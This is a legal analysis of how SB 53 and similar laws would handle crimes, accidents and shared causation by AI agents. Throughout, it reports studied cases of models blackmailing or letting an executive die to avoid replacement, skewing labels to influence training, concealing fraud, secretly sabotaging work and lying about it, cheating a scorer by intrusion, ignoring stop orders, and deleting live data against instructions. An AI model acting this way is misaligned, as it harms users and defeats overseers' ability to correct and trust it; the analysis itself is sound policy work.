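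An investigator should ask whether the developer trained the model on its written reasoning, because such training can teach a model to hide its intent. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes an experiment in which a second model monitored an agent's reasoning during training. Under too much pressure from this training, the agent learned to leave its intent out of the text while still misbehaving. METR notes that OpenAI tries to avoid such training.

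### Running the agent again

An investigator with access to the model can put it back in the same situation and change one fact. If the bank agent no longer makes the transfer when its instructions clearly state who owns the account, the original transfer was probably a mistake. *Position* (2026) describes a similar test for written reasoning, which changes the factor the model called decisive and checks whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) adds that the model must have used the information in its reasoning to reach the answer, since the reasoning can contain that information even when the model reached the answer directly from the prompt.

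Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) ran an unusually clear test of this kind in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. They asked models to judge whether another model had followed its operator's instructions. In all 18 transcripts, the model being judged had refused on ethical grounds, so the correct label was "non-compliant". They also told the judges that transcripts with this label would help train future models not to behave that way.

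Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of its 90 calls. When the researchers reversed the consequence, so that the other label would discourage the behaviour, the figure fell to 3.3%. The transcripts and the correct answer had not changed, so the difference is strong evidence that the model was choosing labels for their effect on training. When it could decline to label a transcript, it still gave the wrong label in 16.7% of calls under the original consequence.

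The result also points to a risk in using AI to review evidence, since the consequences for the agent under review may affect the reviewer's judgment. Models from other developers gave far fewer wrong labels, but Lynch and colleagues had selected transcripts about issues that Claude models tend to treat as morally important.

Reruns show what a model tends to do, which may differ from what it did on one occasion. They also require access to the model. METR could not query the research model that did most of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.

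### Reading a model's internal states

Interpretability researchers try to trace the computation inside a model. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* describes an Anthropic study of Claude 3.5 Haiku that mapped which internal features contributed to an answer. In some cases the model had constructed a plausible chain of reasoning to support an answer it had been given. The researchers could see this in the map but not in the text the model wrote.

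At the bank, a similar method might show whether the model represented the money as belonging to customers, and whether this affected the transfer. An investigator would need to establish both, because a model can represent a fact that plays no part in its decision. Long transcripts also make these methods hard to apply, and many of the Hugging Face transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. For now, the methods are probably most useful for checking the reasoning behind a few crucial steps that an investigator has already found in the log.

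### The blackmail experiments of 2025

In June 2025, Anthropic published the best-known experiments on whether models would choose to commit something like a crime. The experiments covered 16 models from several developers, as Nolan reported in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (2025). Each model worked inside a fictional company and could read the company's emails. The emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair.

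Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. VentureBeat's *Anthropic study* quotes one message that ended, "Cancel the 5pm wipe, and this information remains confidential." The message contains both the threat and the demand, so an investigator would hardly need the model's reasoning to see the message's purpose. The doubt about extortion is the legal question raised earlier of whether avoiding replacement counts as obtaining something of value.

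The models' reasoning is also evidence of awareness. Grok 3 Beta called its plan "risky and unethical" and went ahead with it. When the researchers added instructions that included a ban on using personal affairs as leverage, the blackmail rate fell from 96% to 37%, so some models still used blackmail despite the ban.

In a more extreme scenario, the executive was trapped in a server room during a life-threatening emergency, and the model could cancel the alert that would bring help. Most models cancelled it, at rates of up to 94%. This resembles a killing by omission because the executive dies for lack of rescue, but cancelling an alert is an act, so it is easier to compare with murder than failing to call for help would be.

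### Objections to the experiments

Anthropic called the server-room scenario "extremely contrived". Its researchers wrote that they had forced models to choose between failure and harm, whereas real deployments usually offer other options. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team as saying that the point of the blackmail exercise was to have "something to describe to policymakers". The rates are therefore weak evidence of how often agents would commit blackmail in ordinary use, though this doesn't make the results false.

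A deeper objection is that a model that is continuing a story may not intend blackmail, just as an actor who threatens someone on stage is not an extortionist. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Teaching Claude Why* that Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as it expected an AI in such a story to behave. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

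One result suggests that Claude was not merely playing a part. According to VentureBeat, it blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it thought it was a test. If it had merely been playing a part, it should have had no reason to hold back during a test. However, its conclusion that the situation was real is itself written reasoning, and a character in a story would also believe that the events were real.

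The behaviour has since become much rarer in Claude models. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the work by Kutasov and colleagues, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the test, never resorting to blackmail.

How a developer achieves such a score matters. Kutasov and colleagues found that training a model on scenarios similar to the test made it misbehave less on the test but did not improve its results on separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this kind of training, almost never blackmailed anyone but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Training a model to advise users on their ethical dilemmas worked better and also improved its audit results.

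A perfect score on a well-known test is poor evidence that a particular harmful act was an accident. Anthropic acknowledges that its audits cannot yet rule out situations in which Claude would choose to take catastrophic action on its own.

### Fraud and concealment in 2026

The newer experiments by Lynch and colleagues involve more ordinary office work. In one, an agent built on GPT-5.5 helped a fictional founder, Marcus, close his company. At his request, it sent 11 investors a final figure for the money to be shared out. It then opened files that showed a $35,000 payment to Marcus's personal account and a lawyer's instruction not to send investors a figure until she had approved it. When an investor questioned the figure, the agent drafted a reply that left out the payment, and it later removed the payment from a company record at Marcus's request. It refused only when he asked it to rewrite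 the board minutes.

GPT-5.5 never wrote that it was helping to hide a fraud. Lynch and colleagues infer that it had enough information to realise this, from the files it had opened and from another run in which the same model recognised the problem and refused to send the figure. A court might reason similarly about a human bookkeeper. But the other run shows only that the model could recognise the fraud, not that it did so in this run.

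In 20 runs per model, DeepSeek V4 tampered with the records in all 20, GPT-5.5 in 13, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in none. Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that produced bad behaviour, and they warn against using the figures to rank models. Marcus also directed the work, so even a billion-dollar version of this fraud might fall outside the autonomous-conduct clause.

Another scenario is closer to what the clause covers, although sabotage is not one of SB 53's four crimes. Gemini 3.1 Pro was running a training experiment it had objected to. It interfered with the work secretly in 11 of 20 runs and openly in another eight. In one of the secret cases, it reported success and admitted what it had done only when a colleague asked detailed questions, writing, "I actively hid my actions to avoid detection."

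An admission like this would be weak evidence by itself, since a model can produce a plausible explanation afterwards. This one is much more convincing because it matched both the altered file and what the model had written before acting. Some doubt remains because Gemini 3.1 Pro suggested in 12 of the 20 runs that it might be in a test, though not in this one.

### Motive and intent

OpenAI explained that its models were trying to cheat on a task, not attack anyone, when they intruded into Hugging Face (Klonick, *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, 2026). That describes their motive, or why they wanted to get in, but doesn't settle whether they intended to get in. A student who breaks into a school office to photograph an answer sheet wants better marks and wishes the school no harm, but still intends to break in.

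METR examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the test's scorer and 89 in finding solutions or the records of earlier attempts. The main motive seemed to be the scorer for about 60 agents and the solutions or records for about 30. An AI reviewer classified the agents' reasoning, and METR had no time to check the classifications carefully.

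The evidence of intent is stronger than these figures because it doesn't depend on which motive was the main one. Agents used login credentials they knew were not theirs, and often wrote that Hugging Face was outside their task. In the transcripts it checked for this, METR found no agent that had concluded the attack was an intended part of the test. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that had considered alerting a human, and none that had tried.

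Motive still matters when a crime requires a particular purpose. Theft, for example, requires an intent to deprive the owner of property, and an agent whose only goal is to read a file has no need to do that. Motive can also explain why an agent would aim at a harmful result. In the server-room experiment, GPT-4.5's motive was to avoid replacement, and it wrote that cancelling the alert was "essential to prevent Kyle's rescue". If that reasoning was faithful, leaving the executive without help was part of the plan rather than a side effect.

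### Proof when the developer holds the logs

Most of this evidence belongs to the developer. METR had to ask OpenAI for data because it could not search the company's systems. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed METR to publish only 30. The agreed scope also excluded two questions that bear directly on intent: whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

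Mission Local reports that members of Congress demanded key records from OpenAI "to little avail". Voluntary cooperation can reveal a lot, but a regulator can't count on it after a disaster. Four companies, for example, gave METR information for a May 2026 report that documented 44 incidents of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

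A developer's own account needs checking even if every fact in it is true. Klonick argues that OpenAI had an interest in presenting the intrusion as proof of how capable its models were rather than as a failure to contain them. Under a reporting law, a developer may instead have an interest in describing a deliberate act as a malfunction.

SB 53 sets no standard of proof for what an agent was aiming at. Proof beyond reasonable doubt would be too demanding, because that standard protects people from wrongful punishment and the clause does not punish the agent. Reasonable grounds in the logs to think the agent acted knowingly should be enough for reporting, even if a mistake is just as likely. Arnold and Llerena suggest that the developer could send a simple notice first and the details later if a full report would interfere with the response to an incident. They also argue that authorities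 will need investigative powers to obtain the rest of the information.

If the state later sues a developer for failing to report, the usual civil standard would require it to prove that the agent more likely than not acted knowingly. It could rarely do so without the developer's records. A fair rule would let the state start with the action log. If the log shows that the agent had the relevant information and a harmless alternative, the developer should have to produce evidence of a mistake. A court could also draw a conclusion against the developer if it had destroyed records or refused access to the model, much as courts already can when a party to a civil case destroys evidence.

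Developers could object that they cannot prove what a model did not know, especially when its written reasoning is unreliable, but only they can easily run it again. OpenAI had good reason to shut down its research model after the intrusion, but a law could require developers to keep such models in secure storage for investigators to test. The bank agent's developer could then show that the agent leaves the deposits alone when it has a correct list of accounts, which would support the developer's claim that the agent made a mistake.

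## Accidental destruction by AI agents

Since 2025, AI agents have deleted live databases and a law professor's lecture notes, either by mistake or while trying to fix something else. The losses were far below SB 53's thresholds, but a similar deletion at a hospital could kill people. Whether those deaths would count under the autonomous-conduct clause depends on how the agent came to delete the data.

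### How agents destroy things nobody wanted destroyed

Sometimes the cause is a mistaken belief. PocketOS makes booking management software for car rental firms. On April 24, 2026, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 was working on a test copy of the company's systems and ran into a login problem. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume (a virtual disk), using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. The deletion took nine seconds. Crane, the company's founder, explains in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the volume held the live database and its backups.

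The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. PocketOS first had to restore a three-month-old backup but eventually recovered the data, according to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"*. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had "guessed" the deletion would affect only the test copy. This explanation is plausible because the agent's task concerned the test copy, though The Verge warns against relying on a chatbot's account of itself.

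*Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) describes a similar case from September. Claude Code had instructions to change only a test copy, but it misread where one folder ended and deleted about 48,000 real project files.

Other agents have acted against instructions. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a tech entrepreneur, was testing a coding agent from the software company Replit. He had imposed a code freeze, which prohibits any change to the live system. The agent still deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). It later said it had violated an instruction not to proceed without human approval. It also told Lemkin he could not restore the data, but he then did.

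An agent can act against an instruction because the instruction has been lost. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, connected an OpenClaw agent to her inbox. She asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete and told it "don't action until I tell you to". According to her explanation, which Willison reproduces, the inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which an agent condenses a long session to save space, and her instruction disappeared. The agent then started trying to clear out her old email.

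In other cases, the agent has some awareness of the risk and goes ahead anyway. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes an incident in which a researcher asked an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to end one evaluation. The model shut down other evaluations too, despite specific warnings to be careful.

Anthropic's system card for the model, a report on its abilities and behaviour, describes other destructive acts during the company's own use, such as deleting files that the user had not asked it to delete. Researchers examined the model's internal activity during such acts and often found signs of some awareness that the action was unsafe or broke a rule. Anthropic was more definite about a later model, Mythos 5, concluding that it "is aware that these actions are transgressive".

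An agent can also do damage as a side effect of pursuing a goal. In December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services let its Kiro agent make changes to a system that customers used. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours, according to a Financial Times story retold in The Standard's *Amazons cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages*. If that account is right, the agent deleted the system deliberately, but causing an outage was not its goal. Amazon disputes the account and blames engineers for misconfiguring the access controls.

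One event can belong to several of these types. The PocketOS agent had a false belief about the volume, but it also took a drastic step that nobody had requested, and it knew it had not checked. Public reports often contain too little detail to classify a case. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that Claude deleted a year of constitutional law notes in November 2026 after the law professor William Baude asked it to renumber some pages. In its apology, Claude blamed its own "carelessness", a word that could describe almost any of the cases above.

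### The same mistake at a hospital

Suppose a company keeps the medication records for 200 hospitals, and an agent built on a frontier model maintains them at night with nobody watching. The agent deletes the live records and their backups. Before staff can rebuild the records, 120 patients die, most of them because they receive drugs that their records would have ruled out.

That is enough deaths to meet the thresholds in SB 53 and the first RAISE Act, and presumably to count as "mass casualties" under SB 1047. The table shows the likely results if a regulator judges the imagined human by what the agent knew and predicted.

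| How the deletion happened | SB 53 | SB 1047, final | RAISE Act, as passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong label marks the live records as a test copy, and the agent relies on it after checking | Does not count | Does not count | Does not count |
| The agent guesses that the records are a test copy | Probably does not count | Probably counts: involuntary manslaughter | Probably counts: criminally negligent homicide |
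| The agent loses an instruction not to delete anything | Probably does not count | Open to argument | Open to argument |
| The agent deletes the live records in order to rebuild them, and never considers the patients | Probably does not count | Probably counts: involuntary manslaughter | Probably counts: criminally negligent homicide |
| The agent predicts that patients may die, and deletes the records anyway | Counts: murder | Counts: murder | Counts: manslaughter, if not murder |

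An accidental deletion is not theft, because a human who believed the records were a test copy would not intend to deprive anyone of property and would not obtain any by deleting them. It is not assault either, because a human who did not know the records were live would not know the facts that make an injury likely. Assault also involves physical force, which is hard to find in deleting a file.

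The deletion could still be murder in California, where conscious disregard for life is enough. An agent acts with that disregard if it works out that nurses will give drugs without records, predicts that some patients will die, and goes ahead because rebuilding the system is the quickest way to finish its task.

The signs of awareness that Anthropic found would not be enough to prove this. A model may represent a command as unsafe because it could cause data loss or break a rule, but not as a danger to human life. An investigator would need evidence that the agent had represented the deletion as a danger to the patients.

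The same words could produce a different result in New York, where recklessly causing a death is normally manslaughter. It is murder only if the killer creates a grave risk of death and shows "depraved indifference to human life". An agent that weighed the risk to patients and wrongly judged it acceptable might not have shown such indifference. If New York's regulator used the state's definition of murder, the case in the last row of the table could count in California but not under the amended RAISE Act.

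SB 53 leaves out manslaughter, which lies between an innocent mistake and murder. In the second and fourth rows, a human engineer could go to prison for involuntary manslaughter, yet the deaths don't count under the clause. These rows also most resemble what agents have done so far. An agent that guesses, or that fixes one problem without thinking about the next, is a more familiar danger than one that goes ahead despite predicting many deaths.

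### Whether an accident can be a cyberattack

The crime comparison does not apply to cyberattacks, so an accident could in principle count as one without resembling murder or theft. A broad reading of "cyberattack" would include what the PocketOS agent did to a computer system, because it deliberately ran a deletion command that nobody had requested, using a token that the company had created for managing web domains.

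But the agent did not mean to damage the live system, and deleting a test copy may have been part of its job. The better question is what the agent deliberately did without permission. If it only picked the wrong volume, it did not carry out a cyberattack, just as a removal firm that empties the wrong flat by mistake has not committed burglary.

The destruction might not count as an accident if the agent knew it had no right to use the token. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation and then cause damage, even if they did not intend the damage. If a hospital agent knowingly used someone else's login and then deleted the wrong records, the deletion would therefore be much harder to call an accident.

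### Carelessness under SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act

SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act counted crimes of gross negligence, so harm could count even if the agent did not foresee any deaths. In California, involuntary manslaughter includes killing someone through gross carelessness during a lawful act. Managing a database is lawful, but a careful engineer would not permanently delete a hospital's storage based on a guess.

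The imagined engineer would have some defences. Crane complains that Railway, the company that hosted his data, let a single command delete a live volume without asking for confirmation. Railway also stored the backups in the same volume and did not warn that a token for managing domains could delete anything. An engineer who expected a confirmation step might be careless without being grossly careless. But the PocketOS agent wrote that it had not read the documentation or checked whether the volume was shared, and that it could have asked first. If lives depended on the data, those omissions would probably amount to gross carelessness.

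The lost instruction is harder to judge. A human who forgets an order not to delete anything may be grossly careless, because people can write orders down, but an agent may have no warning that compaction has removed the order. The agent could be held to the standard of a careful human, or compared with a human who suddenly lost the same memory, which would look more like a medical emergency than a lapse. Neither bill specifies which comparison to use.

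The two bills differ more over property. Suppose an agent at a power company overloads a neighbouring company's network and burns out $1.2 billion worth of its transformers, but nobody is hurt. Recklessly damaging more than $250 of someone else's property is criminal mischief in New York, so the loss would have counted under the first RAISE Act if the agent knew of the risk and unjustifiably ignored it.

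California's vandalism law requires malice, so recklessness alone would not have made the same loss a crime of vandalism under SB 1047. To count, the loss would have had to fall under the bill's catch-all for harms of comparable severity. If the agent never noticed the risk, New York's criminal mischief law would not apply either, because it does not cover negligence. SB 53 would not count the loss of the transformers in any of these versions unless the agent had carried out a cyberattack or evaded someone's control.

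### An agent that does not stop

If SB 53's separate item on evading control covers an agent that ignores a stop instruction by mistake, many accidents could count after all.

After the agent started on Yue's email, she asked it at 6:00 p.m. what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent carried on, and one of its comments read "Keep looping until we clear everything old". According to *Incident 1542* (2026) in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, Yue reportedly had to end the program on the Mac mini that hosted it.

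Her account of compaction explains why the agent started without permission, but not why it continued after four messages. It may not have processed them while its commands were running, or it may have processed them and continued. An investigator would need the log to determine which happened.

In ordinary English, "evading" suggests an effort to escape. A driver evades a roadblock by taking a side road, but not by failing to see it. SB 53's wording supports this reading. Its list of reportable incidents includes "loss of control" of a frontier model, which describes a result and implies no effort by the model. The legislature could have used that phrase in the definition of catastrophic risk but chose "evading" instead.

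A regulator could reply that the item is meant to cover models that people cannot stop. For the user, an agent that cannot take in a stop instruction is no easier to control than one that refuses it. This reply is strongest when the user has no other way to stop the agent. Yue could not stop the agent by messaging it, but she could still end the program by hand.

The narrower reading is probably right for a single missed message. If evasion covered every instruction an agent lost or misunderstood, it would include almost all serious accidents and make the rest of the definition nearly redundant. But a model that repeatedly works around obstacles to finish a task could evade control without aiming to escape it. If the hospital agent received an order to stop, treated it as another obstacle and switched to a method the order did not block, the 120 deaths should count.

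An accident far too small to be a catastrophe may still have to be reported as a loss of control, because that category has no minimum number of victims. If the hospital agent kept deleting records after it was ordered to stop, and one patient died, the developer might have to report it.

However, this route does not cover property damage, so it would exclude the burnt-out transformers. It may not cover an agent that nobody tried to stop, such as the one that guessed wrongly and finished in nine seconds. It also does not widen what developers must assess in advance.

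### Arguments for leaving accidents out

One argument is that accidents are ordinary product failures, which the law already handles through contracts and compensation claims. Amazon took a similar view of the Kiro outage, calling it a "coincidence that AI tools were involved", according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. If badly set access controls would have let a human engineer or a simple script do the same damage, a law about frontier models would add little.

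Crane's complaint also shows that a report from the model's developer could miss much of what went wrong. He blames Railway and Cursor, the company whose software ran the agent, and leaves the question of the model's responsibility for later. Anthropic, which developed the model, might not see either company's failure.

Existing law has gaps, though. The law firm Mishcon de Reya says Britain's Computer Misuse Act may not cover a company that negligently or recklessly releases a system capable of causing real cyber harm. Compensation claims also come only after the harm is done, and they may be settled privately, so other developers learn nothing from them.

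Developers have evidence about accidents that nobody else has, and that Railway could not have obtained by improving its confirmation screens. In its study of destructive acts, Anthropic restarted real sessions just before the damage and let Mythos Preview continue. The model was less likely to act destructively if it deliberated first. Strengthening its internal representations of being "peaceful" or "relaxed" made it deliberate less and act destructively more often.

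Another argument, that regulators would be overwhelmed with reports, fails because the catastrophe threshold already excludes small accidents. Such accidents are clearly common. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents did damage with no attacker involved, although Cyera sells security software and has an interest in a large number. But a regulator would not hear about Lemkin's database or Baude's notes under any version of the catastrophe definition, because the losses were far too small.

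Overload is a more serious worry for risk assessments, which developers must write before any harm occurs. A frontier model can make mistakes in hospitals, factories, banks and power stations, and a developer cannot examine every way such a mistake might kill fifty people. A developer that tried would probably write little about each one.

### Arguments for counting them

An accident can harm its victims as much as a crime. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a monitor of AI incidents, includes the case because of the harm to the company and its customers, although it also describes the deletion as a mistake. The entry is partly AI-generated and not an official OECD view, but its approach makes sense for a record of harm. Accidents are usually treated leniently to avoid punishing people for harm they did not intend,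 but that reason does not apply here because SB 53 punishes neither the agent nor the developer for what the agent did.

Regulators can often learn as much from an accident as from deliberate harm, because the same precautions work against both. After the Replit deletion, the company separated its test databases from live ones and began work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. Crane wants hosting companies to require a confirmation that an agent cannot give by itself, limit what each token can do and store backups elsewhere. All these measures would obstruct an agent that meant to cause harm.

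Accidents may tell us less about the future than deliberate harm does, because mistakes should become rarer as models improve, whereas an agent that is willing to cause harm becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable. This is a good reason to investigate deliberate harm more urgently, but developers still take overreach seriously. OpenAI cancelled the October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model got worse at seeking permission and at telling users honestly what it had done. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, thinks the model "mostly just screwed up", but OpenAI considered this serious enough to hold it back.

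The most persuasive reason to include accidents is that a developer's first explanation may be wrong. During hacking tests in 2026, Claude models attacked real organisations after a misconfiguration left the tests connected to the internet. Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records at a company with the same name as its fictional target. On July 30 Anthropic said the incidents were closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to mistake their targets for part of a simulation.

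Anthropic later withdrew that explanation. It found "biased reasoning", in which the models explained away evidence that the internet was real, and a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a task. Opus 4.7 had recognised that the company was real but assumed, without checking, that the company was a permitted target. When researchers reran the test with added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often, which suggests that its mistake was partly genuine.

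Claude Mythos 5's conduct is harder to excuse. In another of the incidents, it uploaded malicious software to a public repository while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation. When researchers replayed the incident with stronger signs that the systems were real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Criminal law often treats people who deliberately avoid learning the truth as if they knew it. A model that keeps finding reasons to believe the systems it attacks are simulated may deserve similar treatment, although nobody has shown that Mythos 5 avoids the truth deliberately.

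Anthropic's reassessment took longer than SB 53's 15-day reporting deadline and used experiments that only Anthropic could easily run. In a case like the hospital deletion, the agent's developer could honestly call it an accident, send no report, and discover a month later that the agent had foreseen the deaths.

This is a strong case for requiring reports of all catastrophic accidents in which an unsupervised agent's own action caused the damage, and determining the mental state afterwards. Such events should be rare enough for a state office to handle. For risk assessments, the duty could be limited to gross carelessness or worse. Adding manslaughter to SB 53's list would largely achieve this for deaths. Developers would then have to examine whether their models guess, skip checks or continue after a warning when lives are at stake, but not predict every honest mistake.

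## Attributing harm to one model among several

An agent that robs a bank or deletes a hospital's records may have had help from agents running on other developers' models. SB 53 imposes duties on each developer separately, so someone has to decide whose model contributed enough to the harm to count.

### The causal wording

SB 53 connects a model to a catastrophe in two places, according to the text in AGORA. What a developer does with a frontier model must "materially contribute" to the deaths or losses, and these must arise from a single incident "involving a frontier model doing" one of the listed acts. The drafters wrote "a frontier model" both times, so, read literally, the model that contributes to the harm need not be the one that commits the listed act. A developer might then have to report an incident in which its model only helped another company's agent. The developer could reply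 that the definition assumes a single model throughout, since one of its exclusions refers to "the frontier model".

The final text of SB 1047, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), instead uses "caused or materially enabled", as does the version of the RAISE Act that the New York State Senate first passed. "Enabled" clearly covers a model that only supplies a tool. But when several models are involved in the damage, it is harder to show that one of them caused or enabled $1 billion of it than to show that the model contributed to it.

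SB 53's exclusion for harm done "in combination with other software" changes little, because it applies only if the model made no material contribution, and the main definition already requires one. SB 1047's exclusion did more, because it expressly counted other models as other software and applied unless the covered model had materially contributed to the other software's ability to do the harm. Suppose a bank's system combines a model that writes letters to customers with one that moves money, and the second model steals. Under SB 1047, the theft would count against the first model only if its letters had made the second model better able to steal. SB 53's exclusion does not mention other models but probably covers them, since an AI model is software in the ordinary sense. The first RAISE Act had no such exclusion.

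The original RAISE Act's "substantial factor" rule applied only to harm that an "intervening human actor" inflicted, so it would not have helped a developer whose model was one of several AI agents. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that the amended act dropped this language and now shares California's broader standard. Under the New York State Senate's amending bill, a developer can still argue that "another person, entity, or factor" is responsible. But two companies can both contribute materially to one disaster, so blaming the other company does not by itself clear the developer.

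### Tests of causation

The simplest legal test is whether the harm would have happened without the act. It works badly when there are more causes than were needed to produce the harm. If two campers each start a forest fire, and the fires merge and destroy a cabin that either fire would have destroyed alone, each camper can say that the cabin would have burned anyway.

Courts can deal with such cases by asking whether each act was a substantial factor in the harm. In California, a substantial factor must be more than remote or trivial, but it need not be the only cause. An act normally fails the test if the same harm would have happened without it, except in cases like the two fires.

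In 1956, the House of Lords used wording close to SB 53's. A foundry worker became ill after breathing silica dust from two sources, only one of which was his employer's fault. He could not show that he would have stayed healthy without the dust from that source. The employer was still liable because that dust had materially contributed to the disease, which meant only that its contribution was more than negligible.

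*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) compares a mathematical definition of cause with the legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test, under which an act is a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions. If campers light separate fires in a dry forest and a cabin burns, each fire counts as a cause, because one fire and the dry forest are sufficient to burn the cabin, and the dry forest alone is not.

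These tests give a yes or no answer. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, add a degree of responsibility, which is

1/(1 + k),

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the actor's own act becomes decisive. If someone wins an election 6–5, each of the six votes is decisive, so k is 0 and each of those voters has responsibility 1. If the result is 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each voter has responsibility 1/6. An act that is not a cause at all has responsibility 0.

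Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, reports that the measure matches, at least qualitatively, how people allocate responsibility. The measure ignores intentions by design, which suits the causal step in SB 53 because mental state is considered separately, in the comparison with a crime.

### Three thefts of $600 million

Suppose agents running on three developers' models break into a clearing house together, and each steals $600 million. Assume that this is a single incident, that nobody was overseeing the agents, and that a human who did what any one of them did would be guilty of theft.

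The total loss is $1.8 billion. If any one agent had taken nothing, the loss would still have been $1.2 billion, so no single agent is a but-for cause of the loss passing $1 billion. But if one agent had taken nothing, each of the other two would have been a but-for cause, because without its theft the loss would have been only $600 million. It therefore takes one change to another agent's conduct to make any given agent a but-for cause, so k is 1 and each agent has responsibility 1/2.

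Each agent has also contributed materially in any ordinary sense, since it took a third of the money. American tort law supports this result. The Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of that law, treats three people as causes when they each lean on a parked car and together push it off a cliff, even though any two would have been enough. If SB 53 required but-for causation, all three developers could deny that their models had caused a catastrophe, and nobody would have to report a theft of $1.8 billion.

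The older wording gives different results. Under SB 1047, each theft would have counted by itself because the threshold was $500 million. Under the first RAISE Act, a developer could have argued that its model had caused $600 million of damage, less than the $1 billion the act required.

The table changes the amounts. It assumes that each agent either takes its whole amount or takes nothing.

| This agent takes | The others take | But-for cause of passing $1 billion? | Degree of responsibility | Material contribution? |
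|---|---|---|---|---|
| $600 million | $600 million each (two agents) | No | 1/2 | Yes |
| $300 million | $600 million and $300 million | Yes | 1 | Yes |
| $399 million | $600 million each (two agents) | No | 0 | Probably |
| $10 million | $600 million each (two agents) | No | 0 | Probably not |
| $2 million | $2 million each (999 agents) | No | 1/500 | Depends on whether the agents are copies of one model |

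The formula measures how close an act came to being decisive, not how much harm it did. An agent that takes $300 million can have twice the responsibility of one that takes $600 million. The agent that takes $399 million takes a quarter of the money but has no responsibility, because its theft and one of the others add up to just under $1 billion.

The result also depends on how the analyst models the event. If the analyst allows for a case where another agent took $395 million instead of $600 million, that one change makes the $10 million theft decisive, and the responsibility of the agent that stole the $10 million rises from 0 to 1/2. Chockler and Halpern found a similar sensitivity in an example where two children throw rocks at a bottle and one rock arrives first. The child who breaks the bottle has responsibility 1/2 in one model of the event and 1 in another. The formula is a good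 explanation of why the but-for test fails, but a regulator deciding what is material should probably look first at each AI model's share of the loss and at how far the other agents relied on it.

### Risk before the event

A developer assessing future risk does not know what other companies' agents will do, so Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame fits this situation better. It is the degree of responsibility an actor should expect, given its beliefs beforehand. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one has live bullets and none of them knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

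Suppose a developer considers what would happen if its agent stole $600 million in an attack like the one on the clearing house. The developer sees a 50% chance that two other agents would each take the same amount, a 30% chance that one would, and a 20% chance that its agent would act alone. Its agent's responsibility for the total passing $1 billion would be 1/2 in the first case, 1 in the second and 0 in the third. The agent's degree of blame is 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.55.

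Chockler and Halpern point out that a court may care more about what someone should have known than about what they knew. A doctor who never learned of a drug's well-documented side effects bears no blame if judged by the doctor's own beliefs, but a great deal if judged by the beliefs a competent doctor would have had. SB 53's use of "foreseeable" suggests the same approach, so a developer should not be able to ignore joint thefts just because it never thought about them.

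### Planners, toolmakers and copies

The three thieves all did the same thing, but agents often have different roles. Suppose a planning agent picks two banks and sends a separate agent to steal $1.1 billion from each. The two thieves run on another developer's model. Neither theft would have happened without the planner, so it has responsibility 1. Each thief has responsibility 1/2, because the other theft alone would have passed $1 billion.

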